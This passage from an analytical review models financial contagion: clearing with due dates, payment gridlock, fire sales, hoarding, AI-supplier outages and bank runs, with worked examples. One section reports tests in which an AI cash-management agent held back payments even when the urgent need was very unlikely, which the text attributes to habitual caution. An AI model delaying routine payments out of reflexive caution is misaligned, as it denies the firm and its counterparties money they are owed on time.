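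Suppose B defaults at noon with 5 in cash, owing C 20 now and a fourth firm, D, 20 next year. If only debts due today counted, C would get all 5. If D's claim also counts, C and D get 2.50 each. Kusnetsov and Veraart show that models with one due date can underestimate systemic risk for this reason, and that two systems with the same total debts between banks can clear differently if the due dates differ. They regard models that reveal new debts one date at a time, such as Banerjee and colleagues' model, as repeated static clearing.

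Later due dates also make defaults harder to identify. In static clearing, one firm's default can only hurt the others. Here a default gives D 2.50 a year early, which might keep D from defaulting if it is short of cash today. The usual method of adding defaulters step by step assumes that a default never helps another firm, so without further conditions the equation may have no solution. Kusnetsov and Veraart address this problem with a procedure that determines which firms are in default as part of the calculation.

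### Large systems and lasting distress

Simulating thousands of banks through time is slow, so some researchers study what happens as the number of banks grows to infinity and each becomes negligibly small. This mean-field limit replaces individual links with the average state of the system. Feinstein and Sojmark derived one from a clearing network in which a bank defaults as soon as its net worth falls below zero, even if its debts aren't yet due.

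As the number of banks grows, independent shocks to individual banks average out, but a common shock doesn't. If 10,000 banks each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing, about 500 fail every time. If the risk is entirely shared, the average could still be 500, but none might fail nine times out of ten and 5,000 the tenth time. The mean-field models that Feinstein and Sojmark review can also include herding, a pull on every bank toward the average, which might come from similar strategies. Stronger herding or a stronger common shock makes the banks more likely to survive or fail together. That resembles the worry about shared AI models, but the analyst sets the strength of the pull as a constant, so it can't rise in a crisis unless the analyst makes it rise.

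The limit suits dense networks of similar banks. Guo and Yan argue that real networks are too sparse for it, since a bank with four counterparties is directly affected when one of them fails. They built a continuous-time model that keeps the local links.

Adding time also lets a model represent distress that lasts. In Feng (2026), *Low-Rank and Graphon Limits for Dynamic Threshold Distress Contagion*, a firm that has exhausted its buffer pays only part of the interest it owes, and its creditors lose more the longer this continues. For example, if A owes B 30 at 10 percent annual interest and can pay only half the interest, B loses 1.5 a year. If A recovers after six months, B stops losing money but doesn't get back the 0.75 it has already lost. Lasting distress resembles an AI outage more than a single default does, because the damage depends on how long it continues. Feng uses the government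 bond holdings of 116 banks mainly to test how well a smaller set of equations reproduces the full model, so the results aren't evidence of how contagion unfolded.

Like static clearing with default costs, both models can have several solutions for the same starting data. In one of Guo and Yan's examples, two banks can either both stay solvent or both default at once, each because of the other. In one of Feng's examples, many firms have buffers barely above zero, and from the same data, losses can stay at zero for any length of time before they start to grow.

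Guo and Yan keep the solution with the fewest defaults and reject as unnatural the pair of defaults that justify each other, whereas Feng takes the path with the most distress. An analyst comparing results from different dynamic models should first check how a solution is selected in each, because this can determine whether a panic is possible.

### Fear of a default that may never happen

DebtRank lowers the value of a claim by a rule set in advance. Feinstein and Søjmark (2022), in *Endogenous distress contagion in a dynamic interbank model*, derive the markdown from the chance that the borrower will fail later. Leaving out interest, they value a claim at

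L × (β + (1 − β)P)

where L is the face value, β is the share that creditors recover in a default, and P is the current probability that the borrower stays solvent until the debt is due. With β at 40 percent and P at 90 percent, B's claim of 30 on A is worth 28.2. If news lowers P to 70 percent, the claim is worth 24.6, so B loses 3.6 today although A has missed no payment. B's own chance of survival falls, which lowers the value of C's claim on B. The probabilities have to be consistent with one another across all banks and all future dates, so today's balance sheets depend on defaults that may never occur.

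In a 2024 revision of the paper, Feinstein and Søjmark connect their model to the bank failures of 2023. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that "concerns about one firm spread to other firms", even if the firm isn't very large or highly connected. Credit Suisse failed soon afterward, and an economist whom Feinstein and Søjmark quote attributed its failure to closer scrutiny of other banks rather than to any link with Silicon Valley Bank. Feinstein and Søjmark suggest that a link in their model could represent perceived similarity instead of a debt. A supervisor could then link two firms because they use the same AI model, although no contract would specify the size of that link.

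Whether such fears can reinforce themselves depends partly on how the model treats time. Feinstein and Søjmark's discrete-time version can have several solutions. Jettkant and Søjmark (2025), in *A Moving Boundary Problem for Brownian Particles with Singular Forward-Backward Interactions*, prove that a continuous-time version with any finite number of banks has exactly one. Roughly, if there were two solutions, some bank would fail later in one than in the other. Its assets fluctuate randomly at every moment, so between those two times they might drop far enough to make failure certain, which would contradict the later date. But the limit they conjecture for infinitely many banks again has multiple solutions. The uniqueness result is therefore weak grounds for ruling out panics in practice, where lenders update their views at intervals.

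All these lenders also estimate the probabilities correctly, given the model. If A's agent reads a false report that C is about to fail, P for C shouldn't change. An analyst could lower it by hand, but would have to assume how many agents believe the report.

### Payments within the day

Timing matters most in the systems banks use to pay one another. In real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems, such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in the United Kingdom, each payment settles individually, immediately and in full. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) explains that banks borrow from the central bank for the day against collateral they could have used elsewhere. They can borrow less by recycling, which means waiting for incoming payments and using those to make their own.

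Suppose that A, B and C all have to pay at 10 a.m. and start with nothing in their payment accounts.

| How the firms settle | Money needed from the central bank |
|---|---|
| Each firm funds its own payment | 60 |
| The firms pay in turn and recycle | 30 |
| The system settles all three payments together | 20 |

To recycle money, C borrows 10 and pays A, A borrows another 20 and pays B 30, and B uses that money to pay C. This works only if some firm pays before it has been paid. If every firm waits to be paid first, no firm pays, and the result is gridlock. Aldasoro and Desai note that a shortage of money at the start of the day can also cause a series of delays that ends in gridlock.

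Queue netting is a common remedy. The system holds submitted payments in a queue, finds ones that offset each other, and settles them simultaneously. A then needs only 20, because it pays 30 and receives 10. Static clearing is in effect an ideal form of netting, because it lets B pay C with money that arrives at the same instant. It is therefore a better guide to a system that nets payments than to one that doesn't. But the system can net only payments that banks have submitted. If A's agent holds its payment in A's internal queue, the central queue has nothing to match with the payments from B and C.

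### The game of paying early or late

A bank saves money by waiting for others to pay first, so every bank has an incentive to wait. Morten Bech and Rod Garratt modeled this as a game between two banks in *The Intraday Liquidity Management Game* (2003). In Aldasoro and Desai's summary, the game can have more than one equilibrium, depending on the costs of liquidity and delay. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither bank would want to change alone.

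In a simple version, banks X and Y owe each other the same amount, and each can pay in the morning or the afternoon. A bank that pays in the morning without being paid has to borrow until the afternoon, which costs it 3. A bank that waits until the afternoon annoys its customers, which costs it 2. If both pay in the morning, the payments cancel out and neither bank bears a cost.

| | Y pays early | Y pays late |
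|---|---|---|
| **X pays early** | X: 0, Y: 0 | X: 3, Y: 2 |
| **X pays late** | X: 2, Y: 3 | X: 2, Y: 2 |

X does best to pay early if it expects Y to pay early, and to wait if it expects Y to pay late. Both paying early and both paying late are therefore equilibria, although the second costs each bank 2 for no benefit. Neither bank needs to suffer a loss for the pair to move from one to the other.

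Suppose Y pays early with probability q. Paying early then costs X an average of 3(1 − q), while waiting costs 2, so X should pay early when q is above one-third. A small change in q near one-third can reverse X's decision. If the central bank cuts the cost of borrowing from 3 to below 2, paying early is better whatever Y does, and the bad equilibrium in which both banks wait disappears.

Different credit terms can produce a worse game. Suppose a bank must post collateral to make a payment, even if the other bank pays at the same time, and collateral costs 3 for each half-day. If both banks pay early, each has a cost of 3. If both wait, each has a cost of 5, made up of 3 for collateral in the afternoon and 2 for annoying its customers. If only one pays early, its collateral is tied up all day and its cost is 6. The other bank then pays with the money it received, so its only cost is the 2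 for delay. Each bank does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and each has a cost of 5 instead of 3. Unlike in the first game, better information about the other bank's intentions would not help.

### When a large bank stops sending payments

A bank can also stop paying because its systems fail. If B's systems go down after A has paid it, B holds 35 and C gets nothing. The money is stuck at B, though no debt has lost its long-run value.

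In *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) modeled a cyberattack on one of the five most active banks in the US wholesale payments network, which handles large payments between banks. They estimated that the spillovers would impair 31 percent of the network on average, and significantly more on some days. A 2021 revision of the paper gave 38 percent, so the estimate presumably depends somewhat on choices in the analysis.

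The 31 percent figure holds even if other banks don't panic. When Eisenbach and colleagues had the other banks respond by hoarding, the missed payments could exceed 2.5 times daily GDP. This isn't a loss of output, since banks use the same dollar for many payments in a day and could make some of them later. It also isn't directly comparable with the 31 percent, which measures a share of the network. Still, it shows that how healthy banks respond to an attack on one bank could matter a great deal.

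*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* also works backward from a badly impaired system to find which attacks could cause it. In the 2021 version, interruptions that began at banks with less than $10 billion in assets were enough to impair a significant part of the system. This matters for shared AI suppliers because a supervisor who examined only the five largest banks could miss a model that many small banks use to send payments, since none of those banks looks important on its own.

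The payment network also changes in a crisis. In *When It Rains, It Pours*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) found that vulnerability to a cyberattack was about 50 percent higher at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic than in the rest of 2020. Payments had become more concentrated and intraday liquidity was tighter. An analyst who builds the network from payments on quiet days may therefore underestimate the damage from an outage during a crisis.

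### Tests of AI agents as payment managers

Aldasoro and Desai, of the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, tested how an AI agent would time payments. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model since replaced by newer ones, to act as a bank's cash manager. In the first scenario, it had $10 to cover two waiting payments of $1 each and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period. It held back both $1 payments in all ten runs.

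Aldasoro and Desai then varied the probability of the urgent payment. The agent gave the same answer in every run at every probability they tried from 50 percent down to 0.5 percent, in nine of ten runs at 0.25 percent, and in seven of ten at 0.1 percent. They describe this as a clear precautionary motive.

Whether holding back is also good judgment depends on costs that are missing from the prompt. At 50 percent, it is worthwhile if delaying the urgent payment would cost more than twice as much as delaying the two small ones. At 0.1 percent, delaying the urgent payment would have to cost more than 1,000 times as much. An agent that holds back in both cases is probably acting more out of habitual caution than weighing the odds.

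In the second scenario, payments of $1 and $2 were waiting, and the agent had a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 and a 50 percent chance of facing an urgent $10 payment. In nine of ten runs, it paid the $1 and held back the $2. Aldasoro and Desai concede that this wasn't fully optimal. If the $2 failed to arrive, the agent would be unable to cover the urgent payment whether it had sent the $1 or the $2, so paying the $1 carried most of the risk of paying the $2 but only half the benefit.

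In the third problem, the agent had to decide how much money to set aside before a three-period day, with costs for liquidity and delay. It chose $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two. Choosing $5 was sensible because that amount plus the likely inflows would cover every payment. The agent reasoned for 5 seconds on the first problem, 10 on the second and 55 on the third. In a separate test, a newer ChatGPT agent filled in a form with similar questions on its own and tended to ask for human help with payments that looked fraudulent.

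The tests are reasonable evidence that such an agent can handle simple decisions cautiously and fairly consistently. They provide little evidence about a payment system, because only one agent made decisions and no other bank reacted, even though each payment the agent held back would have been another bank's incoming money. The working paper leaves interaction between agents to future work, and the abstract of the journal version by Aldasoro and Desai limits the question to whether AI models can "assist" with these tasks.

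Other sources have raised this omission but have not yet measured it in bank payments. According to Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026), the International Monetary Fund warned in 2026 that payment agents relying on similar models and signals could act in unison, though it considered the use of such agents still experimental. *AgentBank* (2026) simulated a pooled account for AI agents that pay one another on a blockchain, with bursts of correlated demand. Pooling and internal settlement reduced idle money by 52 to 77 percent compared with a separate wallet for each agent. Like recycling, a smaller pool is cheaper because less money sits idle, but it leaves less to pay out if many agents withdraw at once. *AgentBank* also measured how quickly automated depositors could empty the pool.

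### When agents react faster than money moves

An agent that passes on an incoming payment within a second lets the next firm use the money sooner, so the same amount can settle more payments in a day. Acting faster doesn't help B at noon, however, because B's agent can't speed up a payment that A doesn't owe until evening.

Whether faster decisions do harm depends on how strongly each reaction provokes the next. Suppose one firm withholds a payment of 1, and in each later round the other firms withhold some multiple of the amount they saw withheld in the round before. If a supervisor can stop the process after 30 minutes, people who decide every ten minutes will have completed three rounds of reactions, while agents that decide every minute will have completed 30.

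| Each round compared with the one before | Total held back after 3 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times as large | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 times as large | 4.6 | 182 |

If reactions shrink from one round to the next, faster agents reach almost the same total sooner, and the supervisor's delay hardly matters. If reactions grow even slightly, the delay matters more than almost anything else, at least until the firms run out of payments to hold back. An analyst who wants to know whether AI agents make a payment system more dangerous should therefore measure the size of their reactions before their speed. The reasoning times of 5 to 55 seconds suggest that one round a minute is realistic for simple decisions.

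Fast agents may also misread a slow system. If B's agent checks its account every minute from noon, it will see 30 times by 12:30 that A hasn't paid. These checks provide no new information, since A's payment isn't due until evening, but an agent that treats each one as a further sign of trouble could decide to hold back its own payments. Giving it the due dates should prevent this mistake.

Human review is a natural safeguard, but it also takes time. Suppose agents refer unusual payments to a person who needs five minutes for each. On a normal day they might refer a handful. If a crisis makes 120 payments look unusual, one reviewer needs ten hours to check them, and the payments wait in the meantime. The referrals would then cause some of the delays they were meant to prevent, unless the bank has more reviewers ready or lets agents release payments below a certain size.

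### What the clock leaves open

With due dates in the model, an analyst can see that B will be 15 short from noon until evening, and that a loan of 15 for those hours would cover the shortfall. Static clearing can't show either. Banerjee and colleagues show how to add such loans from a central bank to firms that are solvent but short of cash. The analyst has to write the lending rule, though, and a central bank may not lend to a firm that isn't a bank.

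A could also solve B's problem by paying its 30 early, since it has 50 in cash at noon and paying early would cost it almost nothing. In the dynamic model it waits until evening because the debt isn't due before then. C could solve the problem by waiting, but it waits in the model only because the analyst assumed that unpaid debts carry forward. C might instead refuse to wait and force B into default.

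Banerjee and colleagues consider this choice briefly. They argue that if a firm in default paid nothing until after the period ended, every creditor would collect the most during the period by letting its debtors pay late. That implies C should wait, but it accounts only for how much C collects, not for whether C needs the 20 at one o'clock or suspects that B will use its remaining cash to pay someone else first. Banerjee and colleagues name decisions about deferring debts as a next step for their model. They expect the continuous-time version to suit this work because it has a unique solution even if a firm that receives more doesn't always pay more. They also note that when sales happen in sequence, a firm may gain by selling before the others do, a motive that a model with a single moment can't include.

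## Adding forced reactions such as asset sales, hoarding and switching suppliers

The simplest way to let firms do more than pay or wait is to give each one a response rule. The debts stay the same, but a firm sells assets, calls in loans or switches suppliers once the pressure on it reaches a threshold that the analyst set in advance.

Asset sales are the most studied of these reactions. Until now, A, B and C could turn their outside assets into cash at full value. Suppose instead that A's 40 and C's 15 are all in one thinly traded security, and that every 1 sold lowers its price by 1 percent of its starting value. A needs cash and sells 10. The price falls by 10 percent, so C's holding drops from 15 to 13.5, even though C has lent A nothing and every firm has paid on time. Forced selling that harms other holders in this way is called a fire sale.

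In *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (2018), Poledna, Martínez-Jaramillo and colleagues turn shared holdings into links between banks. They multiply one bank's holding of a security by the fraction of the whole issue that another bank owns, which gives the first bank's loss if the second sells everything. If 100 of the security exist, and A owns 40 and C owns 15, C's exposure to A is 15 × 40/100, or 6. Using detailed records of what Mexico's major banks held, Poledna and colleagues found that counting only direct exposures understated systemic risk by up to 50 percent. Their calculation assumes that a failing bank sells its whole holding, while a response rule also lets firms sell part of what they own while still solvent.

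### Clearing with a falling price

Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin (2005), in *Liquidity risk and contagion*, added asset sales to the Eisenberg–Noe equation. Each bank has liquid assets with a fixed price and illiquid assets whose price falls as banks sell. It must also keep its net worth above a set share of its assets. A bank that breaks this rule sells its liquid assets first, then its illiquid ones, until it complies or has nothing left. The price of the illiquid asset is

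p = e^(−αS)

where S is the total amount sold and α sets how strongly the price reacts. The calculation starts from a shock, works out how much banks must sell, lowers the price, and checks all the banks again at the new price. It stops when the payments, the sales and the price are consistent with one another.

A capital rule can force a bank to sell far more assets than it lost. Cifuentes and colleagues simulated ten identical banks, each with assets of 100 and, in the basic version, a net worth of 7, exactly the 7 percent required. If such a bank loses 1, its remaining net worth of 6 is enough for only about 86 of assets, so it has to sell about 13 of its remaining 99.

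One test began with the closure of a bank whose net worth was exactly zero, so its creditors would lose nothing at the original prices. No other bank failed when the asset price was fixed, but all ten could fail when the price fell and banks held few liquid assets. Clearing without default costs only redistributes a loss, whereas falling prices can make the final loss much larger than the initial one.

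The number of lenders also mattered when the closed bank's creditors did take a loss. In one example, a single lender failed and sold everything, but the sale was limited to one bank's holdings. With two to four lenders, none failed at first, but all had to sell at once, which lowered the price further and caused more failures in later rounds. With five or more, each lender's loss was small enough to cover by selling only liquid assets. Spreading a loss among several lenders can therefore make a crisis worse, even if they all survive the initial default.

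### Restoring a ratio or staying within a limit

*Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2014) uses a simpler rule, in which a bank always returns to its original ratio of debt to net worth. A owes 30 and has a net worth of 20, so its ratio is 1.5. For each 1 it loses, A must sell 1.5 of assets and use the money to repay debt. C owes 10 and has a net worth of 25, so its ratio is 0.4 and it sells only 0.4 of assets for each 1 it loses.

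Suppose bad news lowers the price of the shared security by 1 percent. A loses 0.4 and sells 0.6, while C loses 0.15 and sells 0.06. Together they sell 0.66, which lowers the price by another 0.66 percent and starts a new round of selling.

Let k be the further price fall caused by the selling that follows a fall of 1. The first fall of 1 causes a fall of k, that one causes a fall of k², and so on, so the total is

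1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

Losses double when k is 0.5, almost triple when k is 0.66, as it is for A and C, and grow tenfold when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price falls until the firms run out of assets to sell or new buyers step in. The multiplier, 1/(1 − k), has the same form as 1/(1 − λ) in Nagaraj and Lee's equation for AI agents that influence one another.

k equals the price effect of selling 1, multiplied by the sum of each firm's holding times its debt ratio, which in this example is 0.01 × (40 × 1.5 + 15 × 0.4). The same security is therefore more dangerous when firms with a lot of debt hold it. The formula works best for small shocks, because after a large one A would hold much less of the security and lose less from each further fall.

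In *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, Cont and Schaanning (2017) assume that firms sell only when a loss pushes them past a limit on their debt or capital. Suppose A's lenders let it owe at most twice its net worth. A price fall of 12.5 percent would reduce A's net worth from 20 to 15, and A would not yet have to sell anything. C could lose its whole holding without reaching that limit. Past 12.5 percent, A must sell 2 for each further 1 it loses. Another fall of 1 percent costs A 0.4, so it sells 0.8 and k is 0.8.

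| Response rule | k | Total effect of a further 1 percent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never sell | 0 | 1% |
| Return to the original ratio | 0.66 | about 2.9% |
| Sell past the limit, before A reaches it | 0 | 1% |
| Sell past the limit, after A reaches it | 0.8 | about 5% |

Under the limit rule, a test with a 10 percent price fall would show no feedback, although feedback is stronger than under the ratio rule once the fall just exceeds 12.5 percent. In conference slides from 2020, Cont and Schaanning note that supervisors' stress tests assume passive banks, which amounts to using the first row of the table for every shock.

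Greenwood and colleagues applied their ratio rule to 90 European banks, using data from the 2011 stress test. They simulated a 50 percent fall in the value of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government bonds. The direct loss was 40.1 percent of the banks' combined net worth, and one round of selling added 245 percent. The banks most exposed to others' selling were often not the ones that had lost most on the bonds, so a ranking based on direct losses would have been a poor guide to which banks were at risk.

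These amounts depend on the assumption that selling €10 billion of any asset, whether government bonds or mortgages, lowers its price by 0.1 percent. But one of the results holds whatever the size of this effect. Splitting a bank into smaller banks with the same mix of assets and the same debt ratio doesn't change the total damage, because together they sell just as much. By the same reasoning, fifty small firms whose AI agents follow the same selling rule could move prices as much as a single large firm with all their assets.

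### Hoarding cash and calling in loans

A firm can also raise cash by hoarding, which means refusing to renew its loans to others. This passes a cash shortage from lender to borrower, the opposite direction from the losses caused by default. Kleinnijenhuis (2019), in *System-Wide Stress Testing & Systemic Risk*, explains that a bank may hoard because it is worried about its own future funding, even if its borrowers are sound. This may be sensible for the bank but harmful to the system, because borrowers may have to sell assets at low prices to repay.

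Suppose lenders in the ring can demand repayment at any time. C gets nervous and calls in the 20 it lent B. B has only 5 in cash, so it calls in 15 of the 30 it lent A. A sells 15 of the security to repay B. The security's price falls by 15 percent, and C's holding loses 2.25. Every firm repays what its lender demands, but C is worse off because of its own caution. If B were nervous too and called in all 30, A would sell 30, and C would lose 4.5. C's loss doubles because B follows a different rule, even though the debts and C's first demand are the same.

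Poledna and colleagues cite Gai, Haldane and Kapadia (2011) among the work showing that hoarding can cascade through a lending network with severe consequences. In *Liquidity risk, cash-flow constraints and systemic feedbacks*, Kapadia, Drehmann and colleagues (2012) studied how banks defend themselves when funding becomes scarce. In their illustrative simulations, these defenses could cause funding problems at other banks and markedly amplify distress.

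Analysts have less research to build on for hoarding than for fire sales. Aikman, Beale and colleagues (2023), in *Macroprudential Stress-Test Models*, a review published as an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, describe research on funding contagion, including hoarding, as still in its infancy. One difficulty is that a hoarding rule needs a trigger. Regulations set capital limits, but none specifies when a bank should start to worry about next month's funding.

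### When customers move to a rival AI service

Customers of a failed AI supplier also react, and a backup supplier that could serve one of them may fail if many switch to it at once. A one-day outage at M, which supplies the shared model, would cost A 25, B 4 and C 6. Suppose a rival, N, has just enough spare capacity for A's work. If only A switches to N, the total loss falls from 35 to 10. If all three switch and N breaks down under the extra load, the loss is 35 again, plus whatever N's existing customers lose.

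The calculation requires each service's normal load, its capacity and the share of customers who switch. Suppose services M and N each normally handle 60 requests a second and can handle up to 100. If M fails, N can take on 40 more, so it keeps working as long as no more than two-thirds of M's requests move to it. If all of them move, N's load rises to 120 and it may fail too. If those 120 requests then move to a third service with the same normal load and capacity, its load rises to 180.

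Such a cascade can therefore grow as it spreads. A service that fails completely absorbs none of the requests it received and adds its own customers' requests to them, whereas a firm that defaults on its debts absorbs part of the loss with its buffer. Customers who give up reduce the load, while software that automatically repeats failed requests increases it. N could also protect itself by turning new customers away. This would keep it working for its existing customers, but M's customers would still have no service.

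This response rule should be easier to establish than a bank's selling behavior, because a firm's engineers may have written the fallback into its software. An analyst can ask A, B and C which service comes next on their lists, how soon their software switches and how often it retries. It is harder to find out how many of M's other customers have N on their lists. A firm may have no list if an AI agent chooses the replacement during the outage.

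### How much the choice of rule changes the results

Greenwood and colleagues tried a second rule on the same banks and the same shock, in which banks sold only government bonds instead of some of every asset. The added loss fell to 23 percent of net worth, from 285 percent under the original rule. The draft elsewhere gives the original figure as 245 percent, but the drop is at least nine-tenths either way. Selling only government bonds lowered their price further but did not lower the price of loans, which made up much more of the banks' assets. When banks could sell more types of assets, including corporate loans, the losses were larger than under the original rule.

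*Stress Testing, Financial Networks and Behavioral responses* (De Bandt, 2017) models four large French banks, holding the links between them fixed and varying the capital ratio they try to reach by selling assets. The 2016 European stress test and the contagion that followed reduced their average ratio from 12.7 percent to 9.3 percent. When the banks sold assets to recover a quarter of that drop, the ratio first rose to 10.2 percent, but then markets marked down the assets they still held and it fell to 8.3 percent, lower than if they had sold nothing.

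In De Bandt's comparison of the separate steps, the relative effect of this attempt on the ratio was −18 percent. The effect was −5 percent if the banks aimed only for a ratio of 8 percent, and the difference comes from the target alone. Contagion through links between the banks accounted for just −0.002 percent, but this is weak evidence about interbank lending because the exercise estimated those links from how the banks' default risks moved together instead of from actual loans.

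*Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader framework in which a financial system has five building blocks: institutions, contracts, markets, constraints and behavior. It is a Bank of England staff working paper and doesn't represent the Bank's policy. An analyst can change the behavior block without changing the contracts. The European version of the model includes banks, investment funds and hedge funds, and it combines defaults, asset sales, withdrawn funding and margin calls. A margin call is a lender's demand for more collateral or cash after prices move against a borrower.

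When these channels operated together, they caused up to five times more bank failures than the sum of what each caused alone. Channels can combine as they did in the hoarding example, where C's demand for cash led to a price loss only because A had to sell. Defaults did the most damage when assets were easy to sell, and asset sales did the most when they weren't.

Farmer and colleagues also varied how willing banks were to use the extra capital that regulators make them hold above the minimum. Banks that draw on this capital can absorb losses without selling assets, but when banks try to keep it intact, they sell sooner and system-wide losses rise substantially. In the three-firm example, A can lose 5 before reaching its lenders' limit, but if it tries to preserve that margin, it starts selling after the first small loss, much as it would under the ratio rule.

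Aikman and colleagues also found that estimates of fire-sale losses vary widely across the literature, and they trace the differences to assumptions about price effects and about whether banks use their spare capital. The largest losses come from models in which banks return to a fixed debt ratio and leave themselves no room to absorb a loss. Pekárek (2022), in *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, drew partly on Cont and Schaanning's approach and found that fire sales added 69 percent to the losses in the 2018 European stress test, whereas Greenwood and colleagues' ratio rule added about six times the direct loss. The two studies also use different shocks and data, so the response rule can't explain the whole gap.

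### Can an analyst get any answer by choosing the rule?

A critic could reasonably object that if losses can range from 23 to 245 percent of net worth on the same data, a modeler can choose a behavioral rule to support almost any conclusion. Adding behavior would then correct an important omission, but the model's results would not prove anything.

Modelers aren't completely free to choose these rules, because regulations set minimum capital ratios, loan contracts state when a lender can demand repayment, and margin agreements specify how much collateral a price fall requires. An analyst can find the limit of 2 in A's loan contract instead of guessing it. This favors limit rules over ratio rules, because a target ratio usually has to be inferred from the bank's past behavior. The rules still have to be tested separately against actual crises.

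A limit can show when A must act, but not which assets A will sell, whether it will find new investors instead, or whether it will sell early to stay well clear of the limit. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that banks may also ask regulators for leniency or use accounting rules to delay recognizing losses.

Limits can change during a crisis too. Cifuentes and colleagues describe how British authorities required life insurers to show that they could survive a further 25 percent fall in the market. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks, and in 2002 the regulator weakened it to prevent forced sales of shares. A model that kept the original limit would have predicted sales that the authorities were acting to prevent.

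The objection is therefore right about exact loss figures but goes too far in dismissing the models. Aikman and colleagues advise against relying on point estimates and recommend asking whether any reasonable assumptions lead to severe contagion, and what would have to be true for that to happen. In the example, reporting that A must start selling after a 12.5 percent price fall is more useful than predicting the final price. A's loan contract and list of holdings are enough to calculate this threshold.

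Even a well-documented rule leaves out sales made to avoid an expected loss. If C expects A to reach its limit, C can avoid a loss by selling first, although nothing forces it to. A price fall of 5 percent might be enough to make C sell. That sale would bring A closer to its limit, and A's agent may also decide to sell early if it runs on the same model as C's.

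## Adding choice when firms decide whether to pay, run or rescue

To model sales that firms make because they expect others to sell, the analyst must specify what each firm can choose, what it wants and what it believes about the others. The contagion model then becomes a game, usually solved by finding an equilibrium. Some games have several equilibria, as with the banks that could both pay early or both pay late. In those cases the debts and the shock are not enough to determine the outcome, and the analyst needs a reason to pick one equilibrium over another.

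### Whom to pay first

In standard clearing, a firm that can't pay everyone splits its money pro rata. *Strategic Payments in Financial Networks* (Bertschinger, Hoefer and Schmand, 2019) lets the firm choose which creditors to pay first, but it must still pay out everything it has until its debts are covered. The choice matters only for insolvent firms, since a solvent firm pays everyone in full. A, B and C have no choice in the original ring because each has a single creditor.

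Suppose instead that A has 1 in cash and owes 10 to B and 20 to a fourth firm, D. B has no cash and owes 10 to A. *Financial network games* (Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Zhou, 2021) uses a network of this shape.

| | A pays pro rata | A pays B first |
|---|---|---|
| B receives | 0.5 | 10 |
| A receives from B | 0.5 | 10 |
| D receives | 1 | 1 |
| Firms in default | A and B | A |

When A pays B first, its dollar comes back and A can pay B again, until both debts of 10 are paid off. D then gets the dollar. Paying B first saves B and costs D nothing, so an analyst who assumed pro rata payment would overstate the contagion.

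Whether A pays B first depends on what A wants. Bertschinger and colleagues assume that a firm maximizes its total assets, which for an insolvent firm means paying off as much of its debt as possible. A then prefers to pay B first, because this raises its total assets from 1.5 to 11. Kanellopoulos and colleagues also consider firms that maximize what is left for their owners. A's owners get nothing either way, so A has no reason to pay B first. For such firms, every combination of payment orders is an equilibrium, even with default costs, so an equilibrium always exists but can't be used to predict whom A will pay first.

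When firms maximize total assets, whether an equilibrium is guaranteed depends on how finely they can divide their money. If they can direct each dollar separately, Bertschinger and colleagues prove that some equilibrium clears as much debt as possible, and that no group of firms could all gain by changing their choices together. If firms must rank whole debts, there may be no equilibrium. Both teams assume that firms reach the largest payments consistent with their choices. Firms that pay step by step from the money they have reach the smallest consistent payments instead, but *Seniorities and Minimal Clearing in Financial Network Games* (2022) shows that stable outcomes can exist in that case too.

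The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Both teams find that it has no upper limit when firms maximize total assets. This overstates the harm, because total assets count the same dollar each time a firm receives it. In the example, paying B first raises the three firms' total assets from 3 to 22, although no new money enters the network. When default costs nothing, Kanellopoulos and colleagues find that the price of anarchy for owners' wealth is exactly 1, so bad choices destroy none of it. If a default destroys 20 percent of a firm's outside assets but none of what it receives, the ratio is at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. If default also destroys part of what the firm receives, the ratio again has no upper limit.

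### Whether to withdraw

Now suppose A owes its 30 to thirty lenders, 1 each, who can withdraw today or wait. A's outside assets of 40 would bring only 80 cents on the dollar in a quick sale, and C's 10 arrives later. If A has lost an amount P, the share of its lenders that it can repay today is

λ = 0.8(40 − P)/30

In slides for a 2014 talk, Anand, Gauthier and Souissi (2014), in *Quantifying Contagion Risk in Funding Markets*, give lenders simple payoffs for this choice. With illustrative numbers, these are:

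| | At most λ withdraw | More than λ withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Withdraw | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The fixed 0.90 is a simplification, since A couldn't pay that much to everyone in a full run.

If A has lost no more than 2.5, it can repay everyone today and no lender has a reason to run. If it has lost more than 20, it is insolvent. Between those values, A survives if everyone waits and fails if everyone withdraws, and both outcomes are equilibria.

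The global-games method picks one equilibrium by giving each lender a slightly inaccurate private estimate of A's loss. Each lender withdraws if its estimate is above a cutoff. A lender whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the others' estimates are mostly higher or lower than its own, so it treats every share of withdrawals as equally likely. The chance that at most a share λ withdraws is then λ. Waiting is therefore worth λ to this lender and withdrawing is worth 0.90, so the cutoff is the loss at which λ equals 0.90, which is 6.25.

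The lenders run when the loss exceeds that cutoff, although A still has 13.75 of its buffer. If they also see a 5 percent chance that a later loss will ruin A, waiting is worth only 0.95λ and the cutoff falls to about 4.5.

A run can also spread between firms that have no dealings with each other. In the model of Anand and colleagues, lenders don't know how much a quick sale would bring, and each failure elsewhere makes a low price seem more likely. Suppose A's lenders start with even odds on 90 and 70 cents, an average of 80, and a failure is twice as likely if the true price is 70. One failure lowers the average to about 77 cents and A's cutoff from 6.25 to about 4.8. A second, equally informative failure lowers the cutoff to about 3.5. If A has lost 5, its lenders run after the first failure, because the loss now exceeds the cutoff.

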